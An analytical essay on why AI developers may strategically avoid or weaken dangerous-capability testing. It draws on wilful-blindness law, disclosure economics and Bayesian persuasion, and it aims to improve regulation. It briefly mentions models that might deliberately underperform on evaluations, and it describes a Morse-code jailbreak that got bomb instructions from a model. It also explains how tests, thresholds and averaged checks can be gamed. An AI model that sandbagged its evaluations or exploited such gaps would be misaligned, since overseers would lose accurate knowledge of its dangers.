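An AI developer could treat an outside evaluator much as Pentalpha treated its lawyer. Suppose its executives believed their model could probably help with biological weapons, and gave the evaluator only the heavily filtered public version so that the evaluator would find nothing. The reassuring report would be about as poor a guide to the model's danger as the lawyer's letter was to whether Pentalpha was infringing a patent.

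According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Court had accepted wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and the ruling may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, that its moral seriousness may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind, and that a jury could simply treat attempts to avoid the truth as evidence that the defendant already knew it.

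The developer that avoids testing would probably escape a finding of wilful blindness. The Court gave no percentage for a "high probability", but a developer that puts the danger at 30% thinks it more likely to be absent than present. The developer also may not meet the second condition, deliberate action to avoid the truth. The Court rejected a looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, because it required no active effort to avoid the truth, and a developer that never gets round to a test may be no worse than indifferent. Cancelling a scheduled test, or forbidding staff to run one, would look more like deliberate action. Some lower courts go further, and one that the Supreme Court cited counted an intentional failure to investigate when the defendant already had facts suggesting that a crime was particularly likely.

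This creates an incentive to stop looking early. If the avoiding developer ran a cheap preliminary test that raised its estimate from 30% to 80%, then cancelled the full test, it would be in much the same position as Pentalpha. Skipping the cheap test too keeps it further from wilful blindness.

The Court also described recklessness, which better fits a developer who avoids checking. A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing but need not think wrongdoing likely. A 30% chance of giving novices real help with a biological weapon could well be such a risk, particularly when the developer declined to check. The developer might therefore escape liability under a law that requires knowledge, but not under one that requires only recklessness.

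Constructive knowledge is what a court treats a firm as knowing because it should have found out, whatever the firm actually believed. The Court did not define the term, but it came close when it described a negligent defendant as one who should have known of a substantial and unjustified risk but did not. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain how this standard might apply to AI developers. American tort law, under which people can sue for harm, already requires developers to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others, and courts treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. In one example, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and someone uses it to build a destructive computer worm. They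 think the company would plausibly be liable.

On that reasoning, the avoiding developer would have trouble defending itself, since it suspected the danger and other leading developers routinely test for it. The unworried developer would have to show that its 1% estimate was reasonable, perhaps because the model was small and had seen little biology in training. The mistaken developer's sincerity would not protect it if a competent tester would have realised that a single attempt without tools proves little, but it might be protected if its methods matched the best practice of the time. The table shows whether a court would be likely to find each kind of knowledge.

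| Developer | Strategically ignorant? | Actual knowledge | Wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried: skips the test at 1% | No | No | No | Only if the estimate was careless |
| Avoiding: skips the test at 30% to escape duties | Yes | No | Probably not, unless it actively blocked the test | Probably |
| Concealing: tests, finds and hides | No | Yes, if the evidence comes out | Not needed | Not needed |
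| Mistaken: trusts a weak test | No | No | No | Only if a competent developer would have tested better |

Of the three standards, only constructive knowledge would probably catch a developer who avoids finding out, and it has serious limits. In a negligence case, a court considers what a developer should have known only after someone has been harmed and sued, and that person must connect the harm to the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that there is little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and that some courts may treat misuse by a third party as unforeseeable. They also warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, since the records might help a plaintiff.

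A safety policy that calls for safeguards once a developer has determined that its model crosses a threshold usually doesn't cover what the developer should have determined. A developer that skips the test to avoid finding out has broken no rule unless a separate one requires the test. If no one can trace a harm to the model, a court may never ask why the developer didn't look.

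## Why a firm can gain by not testing

Refusing even a cheap test of its own product can be the cheaper choice for a firm if a bad result would trigger a costly duty. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a rational person worse off on average, as long as that person stays free to choose what to do with it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and to a note that Frank Ramsey never published. Good's condition does not hold for the firm, because the duty limits what it can do after a bad result.

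A firm that doesn't test must pick one course of action for every possible result, while a firm that tests can pick a different course for each. The firm that tests can still do what it would have done without testing, so on average it does no worse, and it does better if at least one possible result would lead it to choose differently. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms writes the value of deciding now and the value of deciding after an experiment as two formulas that differ only in the order of two steps. The first formula averages over the possible results and then takes the best option, while the second takes the best option for each result and then averages, which can never give a smaller figure.

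Skyrms also sets out the proof's assumptions. One is that the options open after the experiment are equivalent to those open before it. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to check that it is dry, so he can't use it when he needs it.

A duty triggered by finding a danger similarly limits a firm's options. Before the test, the firm can launch its product without safeguards. After a bad result, it can do so only by breaking the rule, so it has lost what may have been its preferred option. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives another case where the theorem's guarantee fails, a game in which a player's actions change the probabilities of the states that matter. Even a free test can also leave a firm worse off if regulators and customers treat it differently once they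 know it has tested.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm is about to launch an AI model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Safeguards cost $100 million and remove the danger completely. If the firm launches a dangerous model without them, it loses $50 million through lawsuits and lost customers, and society loses $1 billion, including the firm's loss. A test costs $2 million and is always right. The rule requires a firm to build the safeguards if it finds the danger, but not if it has found nothing.

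If the firm doesn't test, it has a 20% chance of losing 50, so its expected cost is 10. If it tests, it pays 2 for the test and has a 20% chance of having to spend 100 on safeguards, so its expected cost is 22. Not testing therefore saves the firm 12 on average. For society, launching untested means a 20% chance of losing 1,000, or an expected cost of 200. Testing would cut that by 178, to 22, because the safeguards prevent the harm whenever the danger is real.

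| What the firm does | Its cost if the model is dangerous | Its cost if the model is safe | Its expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches without testing | 50 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Builds safeguards without testing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tests, with no duty to act on the result | 52 | 2 | 12 | 202 |
| Tests, with a duty to build safeguards after a bad result | 102 | 2 | 22 | 22 |

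Good's theorem holds for a firm that tests with no duty to act. A free test would leave that firm's expected cost at 10, because even if it found the danger, it would rather lose 50 than spend 100. The information would neither help nor harm it. If the firm had a duty to act, a free test would raise its expected cost from 10 to 20.

On these numbers the duty achieves nothing, since the firm launches a dangerous model 20% of the time with or without it. The duty can also do harm. Suppose the firm could choose a partial fix that costs 20 and removes four-fifths of the harm. If it found the danger, it would spend 20 and expect to lose another 10. With no rule, its expected cost would be 8 if it tested (2 for the test, plus 20% of 30) and 10 if it didn't, so it would test. Society's expected cost would fall from 200 to 46. If a rule required the full safeguards after any bad result, the firm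 would go back to not testing, and society's expected cost would return to 200. The highest thresholds in Anthropic's old policy, for which Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protection in time, come close to this case.

To state the condition generally, let p be the prior (the probability of danger before any test), S the triggered cost, L the firm's own loss from an undetected danger, and k the price of the test. Not testing costs the firm pL, and testing costs it k + pS. The firm therefore gains by not testing whenever

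k + p(S − L) > 0.

If the triggered cost is larger than the firm's own loss, the firm gains by not testing, whatever probability it assigns to the danger. This is true even when the test is free, so cheaper tests alone would not change the firm's decision. In the example, testing becomes the cheaper choice only if the triggered cost falls below 40 or the firm's own loss rises above 110. A developer that has already built its safeguards, as Anthropic had for the biological threshold, faces a triggered cost close to zero and so has little reason to avoid the test.

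The more reason a firm has to suspect its product is dangerous, the more it loses by testing. At a 1% chance of danger, testing would cost the firm 2.5 more than not testing. The difference is 12 at 20% and 27 at 50%. Society's gain from the test also rises over the same range, from 7 to 178 to 448.

### Sellers who must disclose what they learn

Economists have long studied a lighter duty, under which a seller only has to tell buyers what it learns about a product. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached the result, which they describe as paradoxical, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

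A seller can gain by not testing when the law requires it to disclose test results, because the law changes how buyers interpret silence. Where sellers may keep quiet, buyers know that a silent seller could have tested its product and hidden a bad result. They value the product less, so the seller does better to test and publish. Where sellers must disclose and obey the law, buyers conclude that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they treat its product as average.

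Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. In his analysis, sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, and requiring them to disclose it benefits society. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that sellers in his model who must disclose investigate exactly when they should, but that this result assumes the buyer and seller start with the same beliefs about the product and the seller has all the bargaining power. Such a seller can collect the value of the information through the price. An AI developer can't do this for safety information, because most of the people a biological attack might kill are not its customers.

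Bar-Gill and Porat drop the assumption of equal beliefs. In their example, a homeowner of ten years suspects that there is water under the house. A surveyor could check, and whoever owned the house could then repair any damage. But if owners must disclose what a surveyor finds, this owner does not hire one and hopes buyers will assume the house is ordinary. Owners of sound houses do hire surveyors, to show that theirs are better, so the houses most likely to need repair go uninspected. A developer whose staff privately suspect their model is dangerous is in much the same position as this homeowner.

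In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, a duty to disclose still does better than letting sellers keep quiet, because sellers who are allowed to hide bad news will hide it, and then nobody makes the repair. Letting sellers keep quiet sometimes does better, but only when the model includes complications such as investigation costs that differ between sellers or repairs that buyers can make without being sure of the damage.

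### How much a duty to disclose discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, work out how much a duty to disclose reduces testing when a test costs money. In their model, many firms each make a different product that may hurt its buyers. At first no firm knows how harmful its product is, but everyone knows the probability of each possible level of harm. A firm can pay to find out, and the cost varies between firms. Buyers can't see the harm or whether the firm knows it, and they reduce what they are willing to pay by the harm they expect.

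This example uses simple numbers, chosen here to fit a case that they solve. The most any buyer would pay for a harmless product is $10, each $1 increase in price loses one sale, and production costs nothing. The harm per unit is either $0 or $4, with equal probability.

Suppose first that the law makes firms disclose what they know. A firm that discloses nothing can't have tested, so buyers assume the average harm of $2. Its best price is $4, at which it sells four units and earns $16. A firm that tests and finds its product harmless can charge $5, sell five units and earn $25. If it finds the product harmful, it has to say so, and its best price is $3, at which it sells three units and earns $9. Testing therefore brings in $17 on average, $1 more than not testing, so the firm will pay up to $1 for a test.

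Polinsky and Shavell prove that this gain from testing is always positive. A firm that has tested could keep its sales at the same level and move its price up or down with the harm, which would bring in the same average profit as not testing. Because it can also change how much it sells, it can earn more than that. But a test is worth less to the firm than to society, and only half as much when demand is a straight line, as it is here.

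When disclosure is voluntary, firms with good results publish them and firms with bad results stay silent. If half the firms have tested, buyers think a silent firm is probably untested but may be hiding a bad result, so they put the expected harm at about $2.67. Every silent firm then earns about $13.40. A firm that tests earns $25 half the time and $13.40 the other half, or about $19.20 on average, which is about $5.80 more than it would earn without testing. This gain is larger than before because a firm can hide a bad result and because buyers' suspicion makes staying ignorant less profitable.

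In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces testing without giving any firm a reason to refuse a free test. More testing isn't always better for society. When firms may keep quiet, buyers learn more good news but don't learn the bad. They show that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell when.

A duty triggered by finding a harm changes the result because only firms that test can incur its cost. Suppose a firm that discovers the $4 harm must also pay for a remedy, while a firm that hasn't tested its equally harmful product need not. Half of all tests find the harm, so if the remedy costs more than $2, its expected cost exceeds the $1 gain from testing. The firm would then refuse even a free test.

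### The argument for strategic ignorance

The case for expecting firms to avoid testing comes down to four premises:

1. The costly duty applies only if the firm finds the danger.
2. Finding the danger costs the firm more than remaining ignorant of it.
3. Outsiders can't tell a firm that doesn't know from a firm that knows and keeps quiet.
4. The firm controls the testing.

If all four are true, a firm that cares mainly about its own costs does better by not testing. Each can be challenged.

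Few actual rules require a clear finding before they impose obligations. The European Union's AI Act requires testing outright, and some company policies treat an inconclusive result as enough to require safeguards. This weakens the incentive to skip a test, but under most rules the expensive safeguards still depend on a result that the developer is the first to judge. A firm that has to test may therefore prefer a test it expects to pass.

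Whether ignorance is cheaper depends partly on what a clean result is worth to the firm. Business customers, insurers or government buyers might pay more for a model that had passed a serious test. In the worked example, testing costs the firm 12 more than not testing, and the test comes back clean 80% of the time, so the firm would test if a clean result were worth more than 15. In general, if V is the value of a clean result, the firm would test when (1 − p)V exceeds k + p(S − L).

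A clean result could plausibly be worth 15 million dollars to a large developer, but the value needed to make testing worthwhile rises steeply with the probability of danger. It is only about 2.5 million dollars at a 1% prior and 54 million at 50%, so the reward works best on the firms whose products least need a test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers pay more for a harmless product because a harmful one might hurt them. A company that buys access to an AI model has no such direct reason to pay for evidence about biological weapons, unless its own regulator or insurer demands it.

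The 50 may also understate how much ignorance matters to the firm, because executives may care about the people who would die as well as their own losses. If they acted as though an undetected danger would cost them more than 110 rather than 50, they would test. Executives who care in this way make strategic ignorance less likely, but the rule does nothing to encourage such concern. Heavier liability could also raise the 50.

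### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how buyers' suspicion can force sellers to reveal everything, which is the best-known reason to doubt that a firm can gain by staying silent. Suppose that every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it, and that buyers know this. The seller with the best product reveals its quality. The best of the remaining sellers is now better than the average silent seller, so it reveals its quality too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers can safely assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. If outsiders treated an untested AI model in this way, its developer would gain nothing by not testing.

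Unravelling stops if some sellers really are ignorant. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) model this case in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, where someone with bad news can pretend to know nothing and nobody can verify that a person is uninformed. Polinsky and Shavell describe firms with bad news as riding on the coattails of the firms that never tested. An honest firm that hasn't tested would like to prove it, but a private auditor can't establish that the firm is ignorant. The state has a better chance because it can compel testimony and documents.

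Outsiders judge a silent developer more harshly when they think more developers have tested. Suppose that 20% of AI models are dangerous, that developers with clean results always publish them, and that developers with bad results always hide them. If outsiders believe that half of all developers test, they should put the probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous at one in three. If they believe that 90% test, the probability is 71%, and if they believe that everyone tests, silence proves that the model is dangerous. So a strong custom of testing and publishing creates much of the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom attributed to suspicion. A developer that breaks the custom has to explain its silence to people who know that silence usually means a bad result.

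Laws against concealment weaken this pressure. The more confident buyers are that a firm would have revealed bad news, the less suspicious they are of silence, which is how Matthews and Postlewaite's sellers could get away with not testing. Later models with imperfect enforcement point the same way. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that firms publish less good news when they risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that sellers disclose less often as the damages for withholding an estimate or the chance of being caught rises. Neither result shows that concealment should go unpunished, but punishing it can make it easier for a firm that never tested to stay silent.

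Another limit of suspicion is that it can force a firm to reveal what it has learned without forcing it to learn anything. In Escudé (2024), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, a sender privately chooses what to find out and then reports to a sceptical receiver. As long as the sender can prove at least some good news, the receiver learns everything the sender knows. The sender still gains something by staying "selectively ignorant".

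Outsiders don't necessarily benefit from seeing whether a firm tests. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) compares a sender whose search for evidence is public with one whose search is secret. When the search is public, the sender can commit to learning nothing, and if information is free, there is always an equilibrium in which it does so. When the search is secret and information is cheap enough, the sender searches in the hope of good news that it can have certified. The receiver always does at least as well when the search is secret. The senders in the paper have no duty to test and start out knowing no more than the receiver, so the result doesn't carry over to a developer that already suspects its model is dangerous. But it does show that making a lack of testing visible isn't enough if nobody holds it against the firm.

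If firms begin with different suspicions about how dangerous their products are, outsiders would have grounds to hold a decision not to test against a firm. Polinsky and Shavell point out in a note that buyers would then infer above-average harm from that decision, even where the law requires disclosure. Asking the firm whether it found a danger would help less. A truthful answer would expose a developer that tested and hid the result, but one that never tested can truthfully say no. It is more useful to ask why the firm didn't test, though a convenient answer, such as scarce virologists or a tight launch schedule, may also be true.

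### Who controls the testing

Governments can order firms to run particular tests, and outsiders can run their own, but government orders tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and did not require them to test the durability of the cables. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to test for longer or check whether the smoke was toxic. If a regulator knew exactly which tests were worth running, and could enforce them, a duty to disclose the results would not reduce useful testing. But regulators usually know less than the manufacturer does, and a new AI model's abilities are harder to list in advance than a mattress's fire hazards.

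Testing by outsiders weakens the firm's control only if it makes discovery both likely and expensive. If outsiders were certain to find the danger in the example soon after launch, before it did any harm, and the firm then had to build the same safeguards for 100, not testing would cost the firm 20 on average. That is still less than the 22 for testing, because the firm would learn of the danger without paying for the test. If late discovery cost 200 instead, because the firm had to withdraw the model and rebuild products that customers were already using, testing would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed 40%. That chance is more likely to pass 40% for an open-weight model than for one that outsiders can question only through the developer's filters.

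The test in the worked example was always right, so the developer's only choice was whether to run it. Real tests miss some dangerous capabilities, and how much they miss depends partly on the developer. Even a firm that can't avoid a test may choose its design. The economic study *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail certification is likely to dominate the market, and that a higher standard for passing would be better for society.

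## Weak tests and generous readings

Under a default duty, a developer that refuses to test must build the safeguards anyway, so it wants a test that can release it from that duty. The firm in the worked example believes its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Regulators now require it to build the safeguards, for $100 million, unless a test lowers the probability of danger to 5% or less. An accurate test would free the firm from the duty 80% of the time. A less accurate test can free it more often, even if everyone knows how the test works.

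### The firm's best test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains how this can happen with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds. If he uncovers the whole truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It therefore incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. Convicting is a reasonable response to the evidence, even though she knows he designed the investigation to get convictions.

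An AI developer can do the same, with a pass in place of a conviction. The best test for the developer passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as the regulator's limit allows. Out of 1,000 models like the one in the example, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. The test passes all the safe models and 42 of the dangerous ones, so about 5% of the 842 models that pass are dangerous. That puts the posterior, the probability of danger after seeing the result, at the limit. The developer avoids the safeguards 84% of the time, instead of the 80% it would with a fully accurate test.

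The catch rate is the share of truly dangerous models that a test flags as dangerous. In this case it is 79%, so the test misses 21%. If p is the prior and t is the regulator's limit, the miss rate that suits the firm best is

t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)),

and the share of models that pass is (1 − p)/(1 − t). Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% would cut the miss rate from 21% to 4%, but would lower the share of models that pass only from 84% to 81%. If accurate tests exist, a stricter limit costs firms with safe models nothing.

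In the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and only just persuaded when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features hold much more widely. The developer's test likewise never raises a false alarm, and every model that passes only just meets the limit. An outsider who checked only whether its alarms were correct would think the test perfect.

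The firm gains whenever its test misses a dangerous model, because it saves 100 on safeguards and expects to lose only 50. The default duty still does much better than a rule that leaves the model untested. In the example, it cuts society's expected cost from 200 to about 60, although an accurate test would cut it to 22. The improvement comes from the limit on the posterior. If a rule required a test of any quality, and required safeguards only after a bad result, the firm would prefer a test that caught nothing.

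### Whether outsiders know the catch rate

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge can see which investigation the prosecutor chose. They think this is realistic where researchers must register a trial's design before it starts, or where a drinks company holds a taste test in public. Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. Once the judge knows what he looked for, she can take his silence as a sign that he found something unfavourable. Outsiders therefore need to know how the developer tested at least as much as they need the results.

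Regulators may believe that a test misses 21% of dangerous models when it really misses 60%. Out of 1,000 models, 120 dangerous ones then pass along with the 800 safe ones, so the firm avoids the safeguards 92% of the time. A model that passes has a 13% chance of being dangerous, but the regulators think the chance is 5%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating does better for the sender than the best test, so the firm could avoid the safeguards at most 84% of the time if regulators knew the test's real miss rate. The other eight percentage points come from the regulators' mistake.

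In principle, regulators could notice the mistake by counting failures. If they expect 16% of models to fail and only 8% do, either the test is weaker or fewer models are dangerous than they thought. But the leading developers release too few models for anyone to tell those two rates apart with confidence.

Judging a catch rate therefore means examining the test itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions that developers make when they treat a clean result as evidence of safety. For an existing model, there are three:

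- the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could do harm;
- a model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one;
- the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

When one of these assumptions is false, the model usually still passes the test. Small gaps also add up. If each assumption held for 90% of dangerous models, independently of the others, and the test had no other faults, it would catch 73% of them. A pass would then leave a 6% chance of danger, which is already over the limit. Barnett and Thiergart allow that testing might work for misuse by people, but they don't see how anyone could justify the assumptions for models that act on their own, which might do harm in ways no human would think of or deliberately do badly on the test. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications.

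To measure a catch rate directly, testers need cases where they already know the answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes planting known errors in automated work and counting how many the people checking it find. It also recommends counting false alarms, because a checker who rejected everything would otherwise seem to have perfect detection. An AI developer could plant a case by training a model in a harmless but difficult skill and asking a separate team to find it. This would show how well the team finds the kinds of ability someone thought to plant, but a real danger may come out only through a trick nobody thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release.

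Outsiders who know how many attempts the testers made can calculate one part of the catch rate themselves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces a harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts. Running all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark would catch such a model only 27% of the time. Raising that rate above 95% would take nearly 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest set the paper reviews. If the model gave a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, 299 prompts would be enough.

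If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57% for prompts of the kind they tried. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's view that tests cannot set an upper limit on ability, because a more skilful attacker would try other kinds of prompts.

Outsiders can also check the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests measuring whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A second audit should expose carelessness, but it is less likely to reveal that a method everyone uses misses the same models every time.

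An AI developer's interest in passing its test is already obvious, but outsiders' suspicion alone won't make the test better. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies a seller who investigates a product and chooses what to tell a buyer. The seller gathers less precise information when the buyer can see how much the seller would earn from the sale. A seller whose profits are hidden can use selective disclosure to steer buyers towards its more profitable products, which gives it a reason to learn something about them. Making the motive public removes that reason.

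Some recent formal models of AI regulation leave out the developer's choice of a weak test. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), a developer can release an AI model to a limited group of users to learn how much harm it does. The more users the developer includes, the more likely it is to learn anything. Making the developer pay for any damage is not enough, because it is more optimistic than the public and expects to pay little. The best outcome follows when the regulator sets the number of users and then decides on full release. But the paper assumes that any findings are public and reliable. The developer can test on too few people, but it can't choose a test for the wrong thing.

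*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the regulator's real difficulty by simulating a market in which the regulator can't see what models can do and must rely on public scores, incident reports and news coverage. Keeping a benchmark's questions and weighting secret brought its scores closer to users' satisfaction in most cases, but moved them further apart in a few. The simulated developers want high scores, whereas a developer testing for dangers wants low ones. Dave and colleagues also offer their results only as hypotheses.

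### Combining several results

A developer usually has several pieces of evidence about a danger, such as a knowledge test, laboratory planning tasks and a trial with novices, and needs a rule for combining them into one verdict. The table assumes three indicators with independent errors, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The prior probability that a model is dangerous is still 20%.

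| Developer declares a danger if | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is positive | 99% | 27% | 0.3% |
| At least two are positive | 90% | 3% | 2.6% |
| All three are positive | 51% | 0.1% | 11% |

The tests and their results are the same in every row. Only the last rule breaks the 5% limit, though each indicator is as good as before. A developer can end up using that rule without announcing it. If it decides which indicator deserves the most weight after seeing the results, it can always choose the most reassuring one. It will then declare a danger only when all three are positive, so its real catch rate is 51%, whatever its stated policy.

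The 99% in the first row is probably too high, because real indicators tend to fail together. For example, poor elicitation would lower a model's performance on both the knowledge test and the planning tasks. If the three indicators always agreed, the catch rate would be 80% under every rule, and two of the tests would be redundant.

A developer that reruns a test only after an alarming result, and accepts a clean result the second time, in effect requires two positives to find a danger. If the test catches 80% of dangers and gives false alarms 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, this practice cuts false alarms to 1% but also lowers the catch rate to 64%. A developer that wanted only to correct errors would sometimes rerun clean tests as well.

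A developer may be able to evade a rule that acts on any one positive indicator by randomly mixing models that would each fail, even though such a rule seems the safest. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who sees only a model's outputs and wants to keep failing providers out of the market without excluding any that comply. They prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. A checklist that rejects a model for a single failure usually doesn't meet this condition.

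For example, suppose a model must score below 50 on tests of dangerous skill in biology and in hacking. One model scores 70 in biology and 20 in hacking, and another scores 20 and 70. A service that sends each request to one of them at random averages 45 on both tests and passes, but an attacker who kept asking would soon reach the model with the skill they wanted. Singh and colleagues focus more on accuracy and fairness than on weapons, but the same weakness would affect any danger test that reports only averages.

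### Vague thresholds and moving the line

A rule for combining indicators needs a cutoff for each one, and many capability thresholds don't supply one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that these thresholds "may be fairly abstract", and that designing tests for them takes an enormous amount of work on how attackers might behave. Developers usually set an alert line below the threshold instead. Someone must decide how far below, and a developer that dislikes a test result can revisit that decision.

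Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at Pattern Labs, a company that builds evaluations, want developers to settle such questions before testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* calls for thresholds that correspond to a real threat, that testers can measure fairly easily, and that are clear enough for experts to agree from the results whether the model has crossed them. One example is a model that can write malicious code and move through a network from inside, with a high probability that standard security software won't notice. This is much more precise than "gives meaningful help to attackers". Experts could still disagree about whether a 70% chance of escaping notice counts as high, so the developer would need to put a number on that too.

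There can be good reasons to move a line after seeing the results. The testers may discover that the answer key was wrong for some questions, or that the human experts in the comparison group were tired or badly chosen. It is more suspicious if the developer looks for such faults only when a model does alarmingly well. If a model scores 63 against a line of 60, and the developer then finds reasons to raise the line to 65, an outsider should ask whether it would have examined the line as closely after a score of 57. Faults in a test can also make a model seem less dangerous than it is, so a developer that corrects only the faults that make its models seem more dangerous will catch a smaller share of dangerous models, even if every correction is right.

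### Who has to prove what

Some results remain unclear after honest testing, and then the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the example with three indicators, about 21% of models have exactly one positive result, and such a model has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. If the developer must show that the chance of danger is no more than 5%, it has to build safeguards. If a regulator must instead show that danger is more likely than not, the developer can launch without them. The two rules agree in every other case, because the chance of danger is 0.3% with no positive indicators, 78% with two and 99% with three.

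Like the "cannot rule out" wording, putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to run an informative test. If the regulator bears the burden, the developer benefits from a test that reveals almost nothing, because the chance of danger stays near the prior of 20% and the developer remains free to launch.

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe. They have more money, expertise and access to their models than independent testers do, so they are better placed to produce the evidence. The essay also argues that the possible harm is much greater than the benefit of releasing a model sooner. It compares this approach with American drug regulation, which requires a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it, rather than requiring the government to prove that it is dangerous. The author concedes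 that there is no agreement on what evidence would show that an AI model is safe.

This is a serious difficulty, because the Singapore Consensus holds that current tests aren't yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If regulators applied the burden strictly, a developer would need safeguards for every model that might be dangerous, however well it had tested, and so would lose its reason to test. Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this consequence and think regulators could halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the tests hold with very high probability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes the more moderate approach of treating results as lower bounds on what a model can do and keeping a conservative margin of safety. A developer could still earn some relief by testing well.

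A strict burden of proof can also keep good products off the market. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), firms must pay for trials to prove that a product beats the existing standard. The cost deters many firms whose products don't beat it, and those that try anyway run the smallest trial the regulator allows, because their best hope is a lucky result. But if the regulator demands very strong evidence, firms with effective products that would earn little also decide not to run trials.

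### When a generous reading is fair

False alarms can harm the public as well as the developer. Filters can stop a biologist from getting help with legitimate work, and nobody benefits from a model while its release is postponed. Gekker and colleagues warn that if a test is too strict, people may stop trusting it and ignore it when a real danger appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that further testing to resolve an unclear result can also lose the developer customers. So a developer that treats a mixed result as reassuring isn't necessarily deceiving itself.

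Whether a generous reading is right depends on the costs and error rates. In the worked example, safeguards cost a tenth of what an undetected danger costs society, so they are worth building when the chance of danger is above 10%. A model with one positive indicator out of three has a 9% chance of being dangerous, so a judge who cared only about the total cost to society could let it launch without safeguards, although the 5% rule would forbid this. If each indicator wrongly flagged 5% of safe models instead of 10%, the same result would mean a 15% chance of danger, and the judge should require safeguards. If an undetected danger cost society ten times as much, the judge should require them at any chance above 1%.

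A developer that defends a generous reading of its test results should be able to say how often its indicators raise false alarms and how much harm it thinks a missed danger would do. Saying only that the evidence is inconclusive doesn't explain why it should launch. Its reading would be more credible if it had written down, before testing, what it would conclude from one positive result out of three.

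The firm in the example is poorly placed to make this judgment. If it counted only its own costs, it would launch without safeguards even if all three indicators were positive.

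## Drug trials that were not run or were too small

A drug maker that finds a serious harm has to act on it. Under the US rule 21 CFR 312.32, a company running trials of an experimental drug must report a potential serious risk within 15 days to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the doctors taking part. It has seven days if a patient has an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. The 15 days start only when the company itself determines that the information must be reported. Once a drug is on sale, evidence of harm can lead to a stronger warning on the label, which reduces sales, or to withdrawal.

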